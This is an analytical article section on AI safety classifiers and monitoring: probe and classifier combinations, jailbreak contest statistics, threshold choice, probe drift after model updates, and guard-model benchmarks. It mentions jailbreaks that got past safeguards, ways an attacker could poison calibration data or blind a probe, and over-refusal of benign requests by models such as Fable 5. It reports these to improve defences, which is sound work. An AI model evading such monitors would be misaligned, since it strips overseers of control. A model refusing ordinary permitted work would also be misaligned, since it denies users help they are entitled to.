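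A fairer test limits false positives for the combination as a whole. Sharma and colleagues did this for their chemical-weapons system, which blocks an exchange if either its prompt classifier or its response classifier flags it. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within its false-positive limits. Under such limits, adding a classifier requires stricter thresholds for the others, so the new classifier has to catch enough attacks to make up for those the others miss as a result.

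### Why probes and external classifiers complement each other

Averaging two classifiers' scores keeps information that is lost when only their yes-or-no decisions are combined. An item with moderately high scores from both classifiers can rank above an item with a very high score from only one. How much averaging helps depends on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each classifier has a separation of d′, and ρ is the correlation between their scores among items of the same class. Averaging leaves the distance between the harmful and safe means unchanged but narrows both curves, so that

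d′ of the average = d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

For two classifiers with 90% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate, as in the example above, d′ is 2.93. If the threshold on the average also allows 5% false positives, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | d′ of the average | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical scores) | 2.93 | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.08 | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.78 | 98.4% |
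| 0 (independent) | 4.14 | 99.4% |

Adding a near-copy of an existing classifier barely improves the combination, even if the copy is good. A weaker classifier that misses different cases can help more.

Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern with a linear probe and two external classifiers, separate language models that read the text of the exchange. They tested all three on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts were not in the training data. They set every system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe combined with the larger external classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat the combination of the two external classifiers, which uses more compute and was only modestly better than either classifier alone.

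The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. An external classifier works from the text of an exchange, while the probe uses the activations of the model writing the response, which can contain information about how that model has interpreted the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these internal activations are also much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's final output.

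The gain is less certain for two reasons. First, the researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same attacks they used to test it, which inflates the combinations' measured performance, although equal weights did almost as well when the probe was combined with the larger classifier. Second, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversation, so a limit based on it can hide false positives on scientists' requests.

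Anthropic's final system uses the probe to screen every exchange and select which ones go to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores for the selected exchanges, weighting the probe's at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%. An exchange that the second classifier scores as only mildly suspicious can still trigger a flag if the probe's score is high enough.

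### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can support

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems in turn. The intervals below are 95% ranges for the underlying rate, calculated assuming that vulnerabilities occur independently. They are not from the paper.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
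|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one more vulnerability would have doubled it and put it above the rates of the two previous systems. All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and final systems were equally robust, the final system would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two combined about 15% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a rate of 5.1 is really lower than one of 8.8, the researchers would need nearly 8 million attempts on each system.

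Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest. If all the systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the newer systems are more robust. The evidence is weaker than the 4% figure suggests, because one skilled attacker can send thousands of related attempts and find several related vulnerabilities.

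In the contests for the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight forbidden questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and extra information probably made attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement, but the new questions could have been harder or easier.

The refusal rates are based on far more data than the vulnerability counts, and they don't fall with every system in the table. The final system refused 0.050% of live traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade before it. On their own, fewer vulnerabilities and more refusals could just mean a lower threshold for flagging. The test on recorded attacks is better evidence that adding the probe improved discrimination, because every system in that test had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

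A contest also tests a system only against the attackers who take part. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade (one that draws detailed answers to all the forbidden questions), but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The earlier chemical-weapons system of 2025 stopped over 95% of a fixed set of automated attacks. But when Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week, four of the 339 people who attacked it got through all eight questions. All four succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

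## How the threshold is chosen, and what happens when the model changes

In tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers, each system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Choosing a stricter or looser limit would have given the same classifiers different error rates. The best choice depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each kind of error is.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

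Suppose a request gets the score x. Let H(x) be how common that score is among harmful requests and S(x) how common it is among safe ones, and let p be the prevalence. Of all requests with this score, the harmful ones make up a share proportional to p × H(x), and the safe ones a share proportional to (1 − p) × S(x). Flagging the request costs less on average than allowing it when

p × H(x) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × S(x) × (cost of a false alarm)

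Rearranging gives the rule

flag if H(x) ÷ S(x) > β

β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − p) ÷ p

The ratio H(x) ÷ S(x) is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the score points to harm.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 100, so the operator should flag a request only if its score is at least 100 times as common among harmful requests as among safe ones. A score that just meets this threshold raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to only about 1%, so many of the flags will be false alarms even with the best possible threshold.

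The general rule is to flag a request when its probability of harm exceeds the weight given to a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights given to a false alarm and a miss. The radiologist described earlier, when acting on a 5% probability of cancer, behaves as if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on a 2% probability implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad.

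β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. With β at 100, the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra 0.01 percentage points of false positives brings more than one extra percentage point of sensitivity. An operator can apply this version to a measured curve without assuming anything about the shape of the scores.

### When a better classifier should raise more false alarms

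If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d′/2 + ln β ÷ d′

The next table applies the formula with β = 100 to a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The last column is the number of false alarms plus 100 times the number of misses. Without a classifier, this sum would be 10,000.

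| d′ | Best threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 | 479 | 9,515 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% | 51 | 1,202 | 6,342 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 80% | 0.08% | 20 | 813 | 2,793 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 94% | 0.03% | 6 | 312 | 884 |

When d′ rises from 2 to 3, the threshold that minimizes total cost falls, and false alarms more than double. The operator could keep false alarms at the earlier 479, but the new classifier would then miss 62 harmful requests instead of 51, and the total cost would be 6,668 instead of 6,342. So an upgrade that causes more false alarms may still be an improvement if the threshold is sensible.

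When β is above 1, a classifier that cannot tell harmful requests from safe ones should flag nothing, so it raises no false alarms. A weak classifier should flag very little, because few of its scores exceed the threshold. As the classifier improves, more scores exceed the threshold, including some from safe requests. False alarms decline only later, when the score distributions for harmful and safe requests are far enough apart.

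The false positive rate peaks at d′ = √(2 ln β), which is about 3.03 for β = 100. At the peak, the best threshold equals d′ and the sensitivity is exactly 50%. So under this model, a small increase in d′ should raise the false positive rate if a classifier at its best threshold catches less than half of harmful requests, and should reduce both false positives and misses if it catches more than half.

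If misses are harmful enough to put β below 1, the pattern reverses, and the operator should block by default and allow only requests that look clearly safe. With β at 0.01, the false positive rate at the best threshold is 90% when d′ is 2, and falls to 51%, 20% and 6% as d′ rises to 3, 4 and 5. Sensitivity dips slightly, from 99.95% to 99.88%, then rises again.

Nobody knows β precisely, since both the prevalence and the harm from a miss are guesses. A tenfold error in β moves the best threshold by 2.3 ÷ d′, so the error matters less for a better classifier. At d′ = 3, the recommended sensitivity falls from 77% when β is 10 to 21% when β is 1,000. At d′ = 5, it falls only from 98% to 87% over the same range.

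The cost of a miss also depends on the main model that the classifier protects. If that model could do more harm when misused, β falls and the operator should accept more false alarms. Suppose a new main model makes a miss ten times as costly, so that β drops from 100 to 10, while the developer improves the classifier from d′ = 4 to d′ = 5. At the best threshold, sensitivity rises from 80% to 98%, but the false positive rate nearly doubles, from 0.08% to 0.15%, so users would see more wrongly blocked requests even though the classifier had improved.

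### Keeping an old threshold on a new model

Operators often choose a threshold once and keep it when they update the classifier or the model it monitors. A classifier with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 2.326 has 37% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, sensitivity rises to 57% and the false positive rate to 3.4%, but the classifier separates harmful from safe content as well as before. Raising the threshold by 0.5 would restore both original rates.

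If the update had instead lowered every score by 0.5, the false positive rate would have fallen to 0.24% and sensitivity to 20%. Neither shift would change AUROC.

The stricter the limit on false positives, the larger the relative change. The same upward shift of 0.5 has these effects at different starting points:

| False positive rate before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
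| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

### What real updates did to a fixed threshold

Linear probes are especially vulnerable to this problem because they read the activations of a model that the developer may replace. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes on 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with a released successor, left the probes and thresholds unchanged, and scored the same test prompts again.

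The study covers 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them tested on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. These are six of the results:

| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Sensitivity, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
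| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

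In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts.) Sensitivity doubled, so an operator who tracked only detected harm would have seen the update as an improvement. But under the bell-curve assumption, d′ fell from about 2.06 to 1.84. With the threshold reset to allow 1% false positives, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, fewer than before the update.

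The case in the last row is more dangerous because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and the only visible sign would have been fewer complaints from users.

AUROC was not a useful warning sign, as it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. Shire and Kim also applied a published standard under which a probe is out of date if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or falls below 0.70. Neither condition was met in any of the tests.

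The study doesn't establish how often a typical model update causes problems. Eight of the ten large increases came from nine tests in which the old model was a base model, one not yet trained as a chat assistant. In the other nine tests, which mostly started from chat models, two false positive rates at least doubled and one fell by at least half. But the two groups also differed in prompt format, and only the second group followed a selection rule fixed in advance. The results also depended on the probe's design. When the probes in the second group read only the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, none of the false positive rates doubled, but two other tests showed large drops.

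In a controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data and checked probes at many layers. After 25 training steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The safety training appears to have moved benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though each result comes from a single training run. The damage was largest after the fewest training steps.

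### Noticing the change and resetting the threshold

An operator can check for a shift without labelling anything new by keeping the benign prompts that set the original threshold and scoring them again after each update. The simplest check is to count how many now exceed the threshold. Another is to estimate the new rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the new scores:

estimated false positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ) ÷ σ)

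Shire and Kim compared such checks across 156 combinations of update and layer. They defined "damaged" as meaning that the false positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC dropped by 0.05 or fell below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Any significant change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
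| Estimated false positive rate doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false positive rate doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The general test for a changed distribution catches most damage but also flags nearly half of the harmless updates. Many changes in the scores have little effect near the threshold, the only place where they affect false positives.

A model update can change the false positive rate by changing the spread of benign scores as well as their average. For 63 combinations in the second group of tests, the researchers calculated how much the rate would change if the update had altered only the mean and standard deviation of those scores. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably, the figures were 77% and 41%, so an operator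 who simply adds a constant to the threshold will often get it wrong.

To reset the threshold, the operator sorts the stored benign prompts by their new scores and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them reach it. In the nine tests that started from base models, this returned the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. It did not always restore sensitivity, which depends on how well the probe works on the new model.

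The stored set of benign prompts has to be large enough for the limit on the false positive rate. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold, and the actual false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7% by chance. For a 0.05% limit, the operator would need 20,000 benign prompts to get the same relative precision.

The stored set must also be free of harmful prompts. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance and push the threshold above every benign prompt. In the experiments, the probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. Recent live traffic is a risky substitute for a stored set because its mix can change. In tests that used live traffic to carry the threshold over, sensitivity fell to between 20.5% and 32% when the share of harmful prompts rose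 from 1% to 5%.

Benign prompts can't reveal a loss of sensitivity that affects only harmful prompts. In another experiment, Shire and Kim played an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. They succeeded in three of five attempts for one of the three categories, without setting off the AUROC check or the check on benign scores. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three successful attacks. However, they designed that test after seeing the attack, and an attacker who knew the prompts might get around it.

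Scores can also drift when the model stays the same and the traffic changes. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 scores with a stored sample. It detected about 87% of artificial shifts, after an average of about 40 requests. On realistically mixed traffic, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless the operator recalibrated it on similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have shifted, so someone still has to label a sample to find out whether the error rates have changed.

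### Changing the rules instead of the threshold

An operator can also change the scope of the policy, meaning which requests the classifier is supposed to flag. A flag on a routine toxicology question is correct under a rule that covers all of biology but a false alarm under a rule that covers only weapons. A classifier's measured error rates can therefore change even if it flags the same requests as before.

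Anthropic changed both the scope and the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 within a few months. Its older biology classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch post of June 9, 2026, Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at practical scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Blocking by default like this follows from the cost rule when β is far below 1 and the classifier can't yet separate the cases well.

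Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users quickly found cases that seemed absurd. A reporter for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?", although the same question soon got a normal answer. In cybersecurity, SC Media quoted an IBM researcher who complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

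These complaints involve more than one problem. A question about protein is a biology question, so the classifier may have applied a very broad rule correctly. Secure coding is on Anthropic's published list of benign uses that its cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block, so that flag came from either a classifier error or Anthropic's deliberate safety margin.

The same list makes it easier to tell scope from threshold. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

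| Group | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware development | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, exploit development | block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, log analysis, patching | allow, apart from errors and the safety margin |

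A better classifier could reduce wrongful blocks on log analysis, and it would let Anthropic shrink the safety margin without missing more of the requests in the top two groups. It would still block penetration testing, because the rules forbid it.

In late June 2026, Anthropic changed the cybersecurity classifier in the opposite direction after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic called the classifier improved, but the published results don't show whether it was better at separating harmful from harmless requests, because lowering the old classifier's threshold would also have flagged more of both.

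According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session after the next cybersecurity update than with the earlier safeguards. The post attributes this partly to more precise classifiers and partly to a narrower scope, since a new rule allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but it does not say how much each contributed.

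Switches to the weaker model fell 85% with the biology update of August 7, 2026, but the rules and the classifier changed together, so the same question remains open. Anthropic wrote that people could now get answers from Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but that virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which still ruled out professional research. Some users remained unimpressed, and *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

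Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the drop came from permitting more topics and how much from better detection, and an invented example illustrates why the total can't settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 biology requests include 900 everyday questions and 100 that the new rules still cover, and the launch classifier flagged 980 of them: 880 everyday questions and all 100 others. An 85% drop leaves 147 flags, which could come about in different ways:

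| New classifier | Covered requests flagged (of 100) | Everyday questions flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 47 | 100% | 5.2% |
| Less accurate | 60 | 87 | 60% | 9.7% |

The 85% figure is also ambiguous. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related switches, while the later post on Fable 5.1 applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the invented example, an 85% drop in flagged everyday questions would leave 132 flagged. If the classifier still flagged all 100 covered requests, total flags would fall by only 76%. The two descriptions agree only if everyday questions made up nearly all of the original flags or if flags on other requests fell by a similar proportion.

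Anthropic could separate the effects by running the launch classifier and the new one on the same requests, labeling those requests under the new rules, and adjusting the thresholds so that both classifiers flag the same share of everyday questions. Any remaining difference in sensitivity would come from better detection.

Anthropic has since relied on vetting users as well as refining the classifier. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. The cost rule supports looser safeguards for approved users if vetting works. If vetting made harmful requests ten times rarer, β would be about ten times as high for the same costs, and the best threshold would rise even if the classifier stayed the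 same.

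## Comparing classifiers that are set to different thresholds

An operator can adjust the threshold of its own classifier, but most published comparisons test each product at the setting its developer chose. Developers weigh misses and false alarms differently, so some products may flag content more readily than others. In these comparisons, products that catch more harmful content will usually also flag more safe content. This can happen even if every developer's better models make fewer errors of both kinds.

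Suppose three developers each sell a small and a large model. The small models all have a separation d′ of 2 and the large ones a d′ of 2.5, but the developers choose different thresholds.

| Developer's policy | Model | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | small | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Flags readily | large | 0.8 | 96% | 21% |
| In between | small | 1.2 | 79% | 12% |
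| In between | large | 1.45 | 85% | 7% |
| Flags rarely | small | 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Flags rarely | large | 2.2 | 62% | 1.4% |

Each large model has higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate than its developer's small model. Across all six products, however, sensitivity and false positive rate tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Taken alone, this overall pattern could wrongly suggest that higher sensitivity always brings more false alarms. Comparing models across developers could also make size look unimportant, since one small model catches 93% of harmful items and one large model only 62%.

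The 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. In all five series with more than one size, the largest model had the highest F1 on prompts. ShieldGemma rose from 49.35% with 2 billion parameters to 60.47% with 9 billion, and PolyGuard from 83.53% with half a billion to 91.17% with 8 billion, though YuFeng-XGuard barely changed. But the series had different leanings, with ShieldGemma mostly flagging too much and Llama Guard 4 mostly missing too much. (A higher F1 doesn't prove that both errors fell within a series.)

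### The same problem in medical reviews

Medical researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test often find that the studies with higher sensitivity have lower specificity. *Meta-DiSc*, a paper on software for pooling such studies, calls this the threshold effect when it happens because the studies used different cut-offs for a positive result.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (Barboza, Ramirez-Teran et al., 2026) reviews studies of AI systems that look for heart disease in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some studies used the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, some used one fixed by the vendor, and others aimed for a target sensitivity. Across five studies of heart failure and weak pumping, the estimated correlation between sensitivity and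 specificity was −0.86, which the reviewers interpreted as a threshold effect. They report an average sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 79%, but treat the fitted ROC curve, with an area under the curve of 0.89, as the result that is comparable across studies.

Five studies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and thresholds are not the only possible cause. *Meta-DiSc* warns that differences in patients or settings can produce the same pattern. For safety classifiers, differences in policy could too. If a tester judges two products by the same labels, the one with the broader definition of harm will flag more of both the harmful and the safe items.

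### Fourteen guard models ranked by recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. It ranked the models by recall, on the grounds that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, came first with 84.0%, while GPT-OSS Safeguard, with 20 billion, came thirteenth with 24.9%. The paper concludes that larger models are not safer. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21 (p = 0.48), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

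Ranking classifiers by recall favors those with low thresholds. A program that flagged every text would rank first, with a recall of 100%. Because most of the texts are unsafe, it would also have an F1 of 0.71, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 models.

The models compare differently on false positive rates, which follow from the paper's recall and precision. Qwen Guard flagged 46% of safe texts and GPT-OSS Safeguard flagged 7%. (The paper's charts of correct and incorrect verdicts imply 21% for GPT-OSS Safeguard, but they contradict its tables for every model except Qwen Guard, while the recall, precision and accuracy in the tables agree with one another.) The "ROC-AUC" the paper lists for each model is only the average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold, so it doesn't correct for the difference in thresholds.

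Qwen Guard ranks first because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. The model labels each text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", so testers can choose between two thresholds. Counting "controversial" as safe lowers recall from 84.0% to 46.75% and moves the model from first place to tenth, but it also cuts the false positive rate from 46% to 6.9%. At this second threshold, Qwen Guard misses fewer unsafe texts and wrongly flags fewer safe ones than any of the four models ranked below it, which include ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard. Its false positive rate is only slightly lower than GPT-OSS Safeguard's (6.9% against 7.2%), but it detects almost twice as many unsafe texts.

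The two settings also make it possible to estimate the rest of Qwen Guard's ROC curve. If the scores form two bell curves, not necessarily of equal width, two operating points determine the whole curve:

sensitivity = Φ(1.07 + 0.78 × z(false positive rate))

The last column of this table uses the formula to estimate what Qwen Guard would catch at each rival's false positive rate.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | Qwen Guard's estimated recall at that rate |
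|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% | 77% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% | 71% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% | 56% |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% | 47% |

In the published ranking, Granite Guardian's recall is 15 percentage points below Qwen Guard's. At the same false positive rate, the estimated gap is two points, and Nemotron Safety is slightly ahead. The gaps for the two largest models shrink from more than 50 points to just over 20. Different thresholds therefore explain most of the spread in recall, but the two largest models also separated unsafe from safe texts less well on this benchmark.

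### What the benchmark can show about size

The two largest models' poor results may not be due to their size, because these models also differ from Qwen Guard in developer, training data and safety rules. GPT-OSS Safeguard's score also depends on how well the tester's written policy matches the labels. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it had an F1 of 87.0% on prompts, close to the 88.3% of the same Qwen model.

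The correlation of 0.21 between model size and recall is not informative either, because each of the 14 models' recall was measured at a different threshold. If we replace recall with d′, calculated from each model's operating point, the correlation with size rises to 0.73, but only because of three old-style classifiers with under 0.3 billion parameters, one of which is a politeness detector. Among the other 11 models, the correlation is −0.18.

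Even the original correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a substantial benefit from size, because with only 14 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. A d′ calculated from one operating point is also rough, since Qwen Guard's is 1.09 at its lenient setting and 1.40 at its strict one. The benchmark's safe texts and labels have problems too. Experiments that vary size within one model family are a much better guide.

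Harsh and colleagues suggest that developers may train larger models to avoid false positives. If so, larger models could have lower recall and still be better at telling harmful from safe content.

### The case for a real trade-off

Two papers argue that safer models raise more false alarms. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 chat models that refuse requests, not stand-alone classifiers, on about 1,000 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 600 toxic prompts. The rank correlation between the refusal rates on the two sets was 0.89, and the paper concluded that most models "simply trade over-refusal for safety". The pattern has persisted in newer models. *SSP-Bench* (2026), whose tests include Gemini 3, reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and refusals of harmless borderline questions.

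Experiments on a single model show a similar pattern. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on safe ones. Most of the jailbreak defences they tested also raised both refusal rates.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that any attempt to reduce missed harm "will necessarily increase" false positives, response time or the loss of usefulness in answers. They tested commercial filters, open classifiers and prompted language models on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary or harmless-looking prompts. GPT-4o's results illustrate the trade-off. With a more detailed moderation prompt, its F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.909 on one set of jailbreaks but fell from 0.975 to 0.962 on harmless prompts that look harmful.

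There are also good theoretical reasons to expect a trade-off. Lowering a threshold never removes false positives, and some harmful requests are word for word the same as innocent ones. Attackers also adapt, because once a classifier catches the obvious attacks, they have a reason to disguise their requests as innocent ones. After every upgrade, however good the new classifier is, an operator may therefore still face a hard choice between catching more harmful requests and blocking fewer innocent ones.

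An operator with a fixed classifier can only reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, but a developer can reduce both by replacing it with a classifier that has a better ROC curve. A correlation between the two error rates across products doesn't rule this out, as the invented example with six models shows.

*OR-Bench* itself contains large differences between models that refused about the same share of safe prompts:

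| Chat model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 62.1% |
| Mistral Medium | 13.9% | 77.5% |
| Mistral Small | 13.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 13.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 12.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 96.5% |

Models that refuse similar shares of toxic prompts can differ just as widely in how many safe prompts they refuse. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus all refused between 96% and 99% of toxic prompts, but they refused 12.7%, 43.8% and 91.0% of the safe ones, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage because it was one of three models used to decide which prompts counted as safe, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was another and refused 88.0% of them. These safe prompts are also unusually difficult, since Cui and colleagues picked ones that at least three leading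 models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9.0% of the full collection of 80,000 safe prompts.

Changes between related models can be of either kind:

| Change | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, early 2023 to January 2024 | 57.4% → 12.7% | 94.7% → 62.1% | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 69.3% → 37.7% | 95.0% → 78.7% | 1.1 → 1.1 |
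| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% → 43.8% | 98.1% → 97.0% | 0.7 → 2.0 |

The first two changes look almost exactly like threshold shifts. In the third, refusals of safe prompts fell by more than half while refusals of toxic prompts barely changed. Cui and colleagues are therefore right that many models traded one error for the other, but the third change shows that a developer can reduce one error with little effect on the other.

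Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that every improvement makes something else worse. Their results don't establish this, partly because they count waiting time as a drawback, so a slower model that produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives would still fit the hypothesis. The results do show that no product was best at everything, but this is a weaker claim.

Results for one pair of products contradict the stronger claim. Enkrypt AI's filter scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets and took about a seventh of the time. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so an independent test would be more convincing. The hypothesis might still hold for the best products available at a given moment, when an operator has no better classifier to switch to until someone releases one.

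### Comparing at the same false positive rate

The Artificial Analysis results cover about 1,700 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 real user prompts from ToxicChat, and 450 prompts from XSTest. In the chart of recall against specificity, some products caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis recommends a restrictive product for uses such as child safety and a permissive one for consumer chat.

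This is sensible advice for products that return only a verdict. If a product also returns a score, the customer can move the threshold, so a product that looks restrictive by default might also be the best choice for permissive use. Whether a product looks restrictive or permissive can also depend on the test. ShieldGemma flagged too much safe content in tests by Wu and colleagues, but in tests by Harsh and colleagues it flagged only 12% of safe texts and missed more than half of the unsafe ones.

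A fairer method is to compare recall at a fixed false positive rate. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iris Content Guard*, a report on a guard model from the company Reflection. At default settings, their model and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on user requests. They were far apart when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests:

| Model | F1 at default setting | Recall at 5% false positives |
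|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% |

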